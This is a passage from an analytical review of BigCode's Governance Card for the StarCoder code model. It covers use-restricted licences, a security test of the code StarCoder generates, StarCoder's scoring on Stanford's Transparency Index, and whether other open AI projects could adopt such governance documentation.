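Li and colleagues justify the restrictions by the same lack of control, since a company can shut down an online service but it is nearly impossible to take back a model once people have downloaded it. They argue that open development without guardrails carries a higher risk of misuse, and they describe the licence's restrictions as enforceable. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, an author of both the StarCoder paper and the card, had already described such licences in a 2022 article for the OECD as a practical tool for applying its principles on trustworthy AI.

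This is a good argument for having some safeguard, but it doesn't show that a licence is effective. Someone who writes ransomware is already breaking the law and is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence too. The restrictions probably have more influence on established companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect. These companies also bear most of the burden, because they have to check whether their products comply.

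Most developers of popular models have chosen simpler terms. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models of this kind on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, a group that includes Meta's Llama licence and the RAIL family. Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, came with a separate policy on prohibited uses. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% and mostly used Apache 2.0. Use restrictions are now a minority choice among the most-downloaded models, although older models may still rank highly.

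The idea still has supporters. Chae and colleagues want developers to combine a model card with safety information, a standard acceptable-use policy, and a licence that makes the policy binding. OpenRAIL-M did much of this in 2023 by putting the restrictions in the licence and requiring a model card to go with the model.

### Software security

The Governance Card has a section for each of two of the project's three social concerns, consent and privacy, but none for the third, software security. It mentions that people could use a code model to write malware and that the model could recommend code with security flaws. The project invites people to report malicious code in The Stack and promises to remove it in later versions. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the licence's list of forbidden uses.

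Li and colleagues report that a Hugging Face scanner flagged 654 files in The Stack as unsafe, and that the project removed them before releasing version 1.2. The card does not mention that the working group on law, ethics and governance also decided against publishing the malicious files as a separate dataset, although security researchers could have used it.

The card also leaves out a security test of the model. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on 40 programming tasks that make it easy to introduce a known vulnerability, such as a way for outsiders to run commands on a database, and generated 25 answers to each. When the model was given only the code before the gap it had to fill, 340 of its 855 valid answers (39.8%) contained the vulnerability. When it was also given the code after the gap, 35.9% did. OpenAI's Codex model had a rate of 42.3%. The tasks were designed to invite mistakes,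 so these are not the rates to expect in everyday programming, but StarCoder's code clearly still needed a security review.

The licence does not protect against this second danger. Its ban on malware applies to people who intend harm, so a programmer who puts a flawed suggestion from StarCoder into a product has broken none of the rules.

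## How others have used the card

Since 2023, some people have cited the Governance Card as evidence of how BigCode worked, most visibly in a Stanford index of how transparent AI developers are. Others have presented it as an example for new projects, which was one of its authors' aims. There is much more evidence of the first use.

### The Transparency Index

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer has disclosed the size of its training data. Foundation models are large AI models that other people adapt for their own purposes. For the first edition, in October 2023, the Stanford team looked for the answers itself. For the May 2024 edition, it asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. Their average score was 58, and StarCoder scored highest, with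 85.

BigCode's report, published as Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), cites the card for only 12 of the 85 points. For seven of them, the card is the only source cited. The other five, which cover the use of human labour, the employer of the data workers, outside partners, training objectives and channels for feedback, also rely on other sources, usually the StarCoder paper.

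| Indicator | What it asks for | What the card supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Labour protections | Safeguards for data workers, for example for their mental health | The minimum pay rates |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips | 512 A100 GPUs |
| Hardware owner | Who owned the chips | Hugging Face |
| Wider environmental impact | Effects other than carbon emissions, such as water use | Energy overhead and grid carbon intensity at two sites |
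| Release decision | The procedure for deciding whether to release | The licence terms |
| Release process | How the release happened, for example who had access at each stage | The licence terms |
| Government inquiries | A summary of inquiries received | A meeting at the European Parliament |

Without these seven points, StarCoder would have scored 78, still 20 above the average. The card may have contributed fewer than seven points, because BigCode could have cited the StarCoder paper for some of them, including the hardware.

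The point for the release decision is hard to justify. The indicator requires a "clear protocol that discusses the decision-making process", but BigCode's whole answer was that it releases the model openly "with use-case restrictions as documented in the governance card and openrail license". *The BigCode Project Governance Card* explains in a few sentences what the licence allows and forbids, but not who had to approve the release, which tests StarCoder had to pass first, or what finding would have stopped it. The published report does not explain why the scorers gave the point. They accepted the same answer for the release process, although the card's timeline would have been better evidence for that.

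The environmental point is doubtful too. The scorers reasoned that readers could compare the energy overheads of the two data centres to see which was more efficient, but the card uses the same overhead, 1.2, for both. The overhead and the grid's carbon intensity are also just inputs to the carbon estimate, which earned StarCoder a separate point. Similarly, BigCode's pay rule earned one point for wages and another for labour protections.

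The card describes the cluster as Hugging Face's, but its carbon estimate places the machines in an Amazon data centre, so Amazon may well have owned them and rented them out.

As these awards show, a point can mean little. The scorers checked that a developer had given an answer, but they seem to have been generous about whether it fitted the question. Another of BigCode's points, unrelated to the card, suggests that they did not always check the numbers either. BigCode reported that StarCoder took 11,208 hours to build, which is 467 days, or about twice the time between the project's announcement and the model's release. BigCode apparently submitted the GPU hours for the final step, the extra training on Python, which 512 GPUs could finish in less than a day. The figure is 3.5% of the 320,256 GPU hours that StarCoderBase took, and the StarCoder paper gives the same percentage for the Python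 step.

### What the card could not supply

The report marks 16 of BigCode's answers as new disclosures, 12 of which scored. One was the total computation used in training, 8.46 × 10²² operations; the card had given only GPU hours. An outsider could already have estimated this closely with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that gives 9.3 × 10²².

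Half of the 12 new answers that scored concerned rules for using the model. BigCode said that anyone who suspects a breach of the licence can report it by email, on GitHub or on Hugging Face. It promised to tell the user which term they had allegedly broken, and to take appeals through the same channels. This procedure is thin and relies on strangers noticing a breach, but the card has none. Unlike the card, the report also names the ServiceNow products built on StarCoder, which include the text-to-code tool and one for summarising text.

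StarCoder scored zero on all five indicators for risk mitigation. BigCode had cited its removal of malicious files and its tools for tracing generated code. The scorers replied that these were safeguards for the data, whereas the indicators cover changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A fuller card would not have raised the score, because BigCode's main precautions were to filter the data before training and restrict users afterwards.

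Most of the other missing points concerned what happened after the release, including how many people the model affected and in which countries and industries. BigCode could report 18,712 downloads in the month before 12 February 2024 and 118 applications on Hugging Face that used StarCoder, but not who had downloaded the model or built the applications. A document published on the day of a release cannot contain such information, and a project that gives its model away may never be able to collect it.

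### Summaries and copied errors

The Turing Way, the online handbook on open research, includes a case study openly based on the card. It covers how BigCode collected code, handled opt-outs and masked personal data. It leaves out the steering committee, the budget and the model licence, so readers don't learn who had authority over the project. Much of the wording comes straight from the card, and the text switches between "we" and "they" when referring to BigCode.

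The handbook has close ties to The Alan Turing Institute, where one of the card's authors worked, so its praise is not independent. *BigCode*, a post on the OECD's website about AI policy, is even less independent, since its writers speak for the project. They present the card as a new kind of document, inspired by model cards and by the product notes that companies such as Meta and Microsoft publish. They hope it will guide future projects and show policymakers how much an open project can document. The AI Alliance's *BigCode*, a project page from a network of AI organisations, only lists the card among BigCode's contributions.

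Writers who rely on the card also risk repeating its mistakes. The Turing Way copies the false claim that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause. Both The Turing Way and the OECD post say that the detector for personal data was trained on "22,950 secrets", and the OECD post also copies the card's total for SantaCoder's emissions, which is too low.

BigCode even gave the Transparency Index the wrong year for the meeting at the European Parliament, because it answered the question about government inquiries by quoting the card's entry. These errors don't change the overall picture of BigCode, but they show why a document meant for reuse needs corrections after publication.

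### Governance in other open projects

The Transparency Index, the handbook and the OECD post cite or summarise the card, but none mentions another project that has adopted it by writing its own governance card. Such projects may still exist, and a project could borrow ideas from the card without using its name, so it is hard to know how far the card's influence extends.

Research on similar projects gives some idea of what a governance card would add. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. Jennifer Ding co-wrote both the paper and the Governance Card. BigCode was not among the 14 projects, but its predecessor BigScience was. A BigScience interviewee called BigCode its "spiritual successor" and said it had learned from what went wrong, with more direction from the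 start and "less experimental working groups". This helps explain why BigCode had a strong steering committee, and new projects would want to know it.

Many projects already write down their rules, but mainly for their partners. AI Singapore, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, requires a contract for most outside contributions. The grant agreement for OpenGPT-X, a collaboration of ten German organisations, sets out each partner's role. A governance card would give a similar account to outsiders, including the people whose data a project uses.

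Other projects are less formal. At EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the core team has the final say over the two main software libraries, while volunteers organise their own projects. EleutherAI's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that "there isn't one governance to rule them all". BigCode's arrangements would therefore suit some projects badly, but any project faces the same questions, such as who has the final say.

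The interviews also suggest that developers value records of what can go wrong. A researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2 praised the training logs from BLOOM and Meta's OPT model, which describe such problems over hundreds of pages. The Governance Card includes little of this, so the organisers of a new project can learn what BigCode chose but not much about which problems to expect.

Linåker and colleagues make more than 20 recommendations, including clearer records of where data comes from and governance that combines central control with community initiative. They do not ask projects to publish an account of how they are run. They were struck that safety and responsible AI hardly came up in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. A governance card could help, since BigCode's has a list of social concerns and a project that copied the format would have to write something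 under that heading.

### Why model cards spread

The model card shows that a format can catch on when a platform builds it in. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and after some of them moved to Hugging Face, the platform added the cards to its model pages as text files with a header for standard details. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the platform's 500 most-downloaded models had one by January 2026. Hugging Face has no built-in place for a governance card, so BigCode had to store its own as a dataset.

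The amount of detail in the 500 models' cards depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the number of downloads. About a quarter of the models had no safety-specific fields, and only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Many cards included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. Developers rarely disclosed whether another model had supplied training data or feedback, so users could not tell where a model's behaviour came from.

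A standard governance card could likewise have a heading for every topic and very little under some of them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to present themselves favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. These would be harder to do for governance than for a model, because anyone can download StarCoder and test it, but only insiders know whether the steering committee ever overruled a working group.

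### Should other projects copy it?

Effort is the most obvious obstacle. According to the card's text on Hugging Face, both host companies committed ethics, governance and legal resources to BigCode. Few volunteer projects have such resources. Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages, told Linåker and colleagues that it follows academic and community conventions on licensing because it cannot afford much legal advice. Many projects also end too soon to make a long document worthwhile. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said that many open AI projects disappear after a month or two. BigCode lasted much longer, but even it stopped updating its card within months.

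The card is also awkward to copy because it is a finished account with no blank fields. A new team would have to work out the questions from BigCode's answers, and would probably miss the ones BigCode never addressed, such as how to replace the leaders.

The law also gives developers little reason to publish a governance card. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act generally exempts models under free and open-source licences from the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. StarCoder used less than a hundredth of that. Its use restrictions might still disqualify it from the exemption, but the required documentation covers matters such as training data, capabilities and intended use. A developer could complete it without explaining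 who made the decisions.

The Transparency Index provides the best argument for a common format. When the Stanford team asked them specific questions, all 14 developers disclosed something new, on 16.6 indicators on average. This included BigCode, which had already published a long paper and the Governance Card. Specific questions seem to draw out facts that developers omit when they choose their own headings, even if the scorers sometimes accept weak answers.

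A one-page questionnaire would therefore probably spread further than the full card, and most projects could complete it within a day. The questions could cover who can overrule whom, who paid and what they stand to gain, who approved the release, and which decisions members disputed. BigCode's card covers the first fairly well, the second only in part, and the last two not at all.
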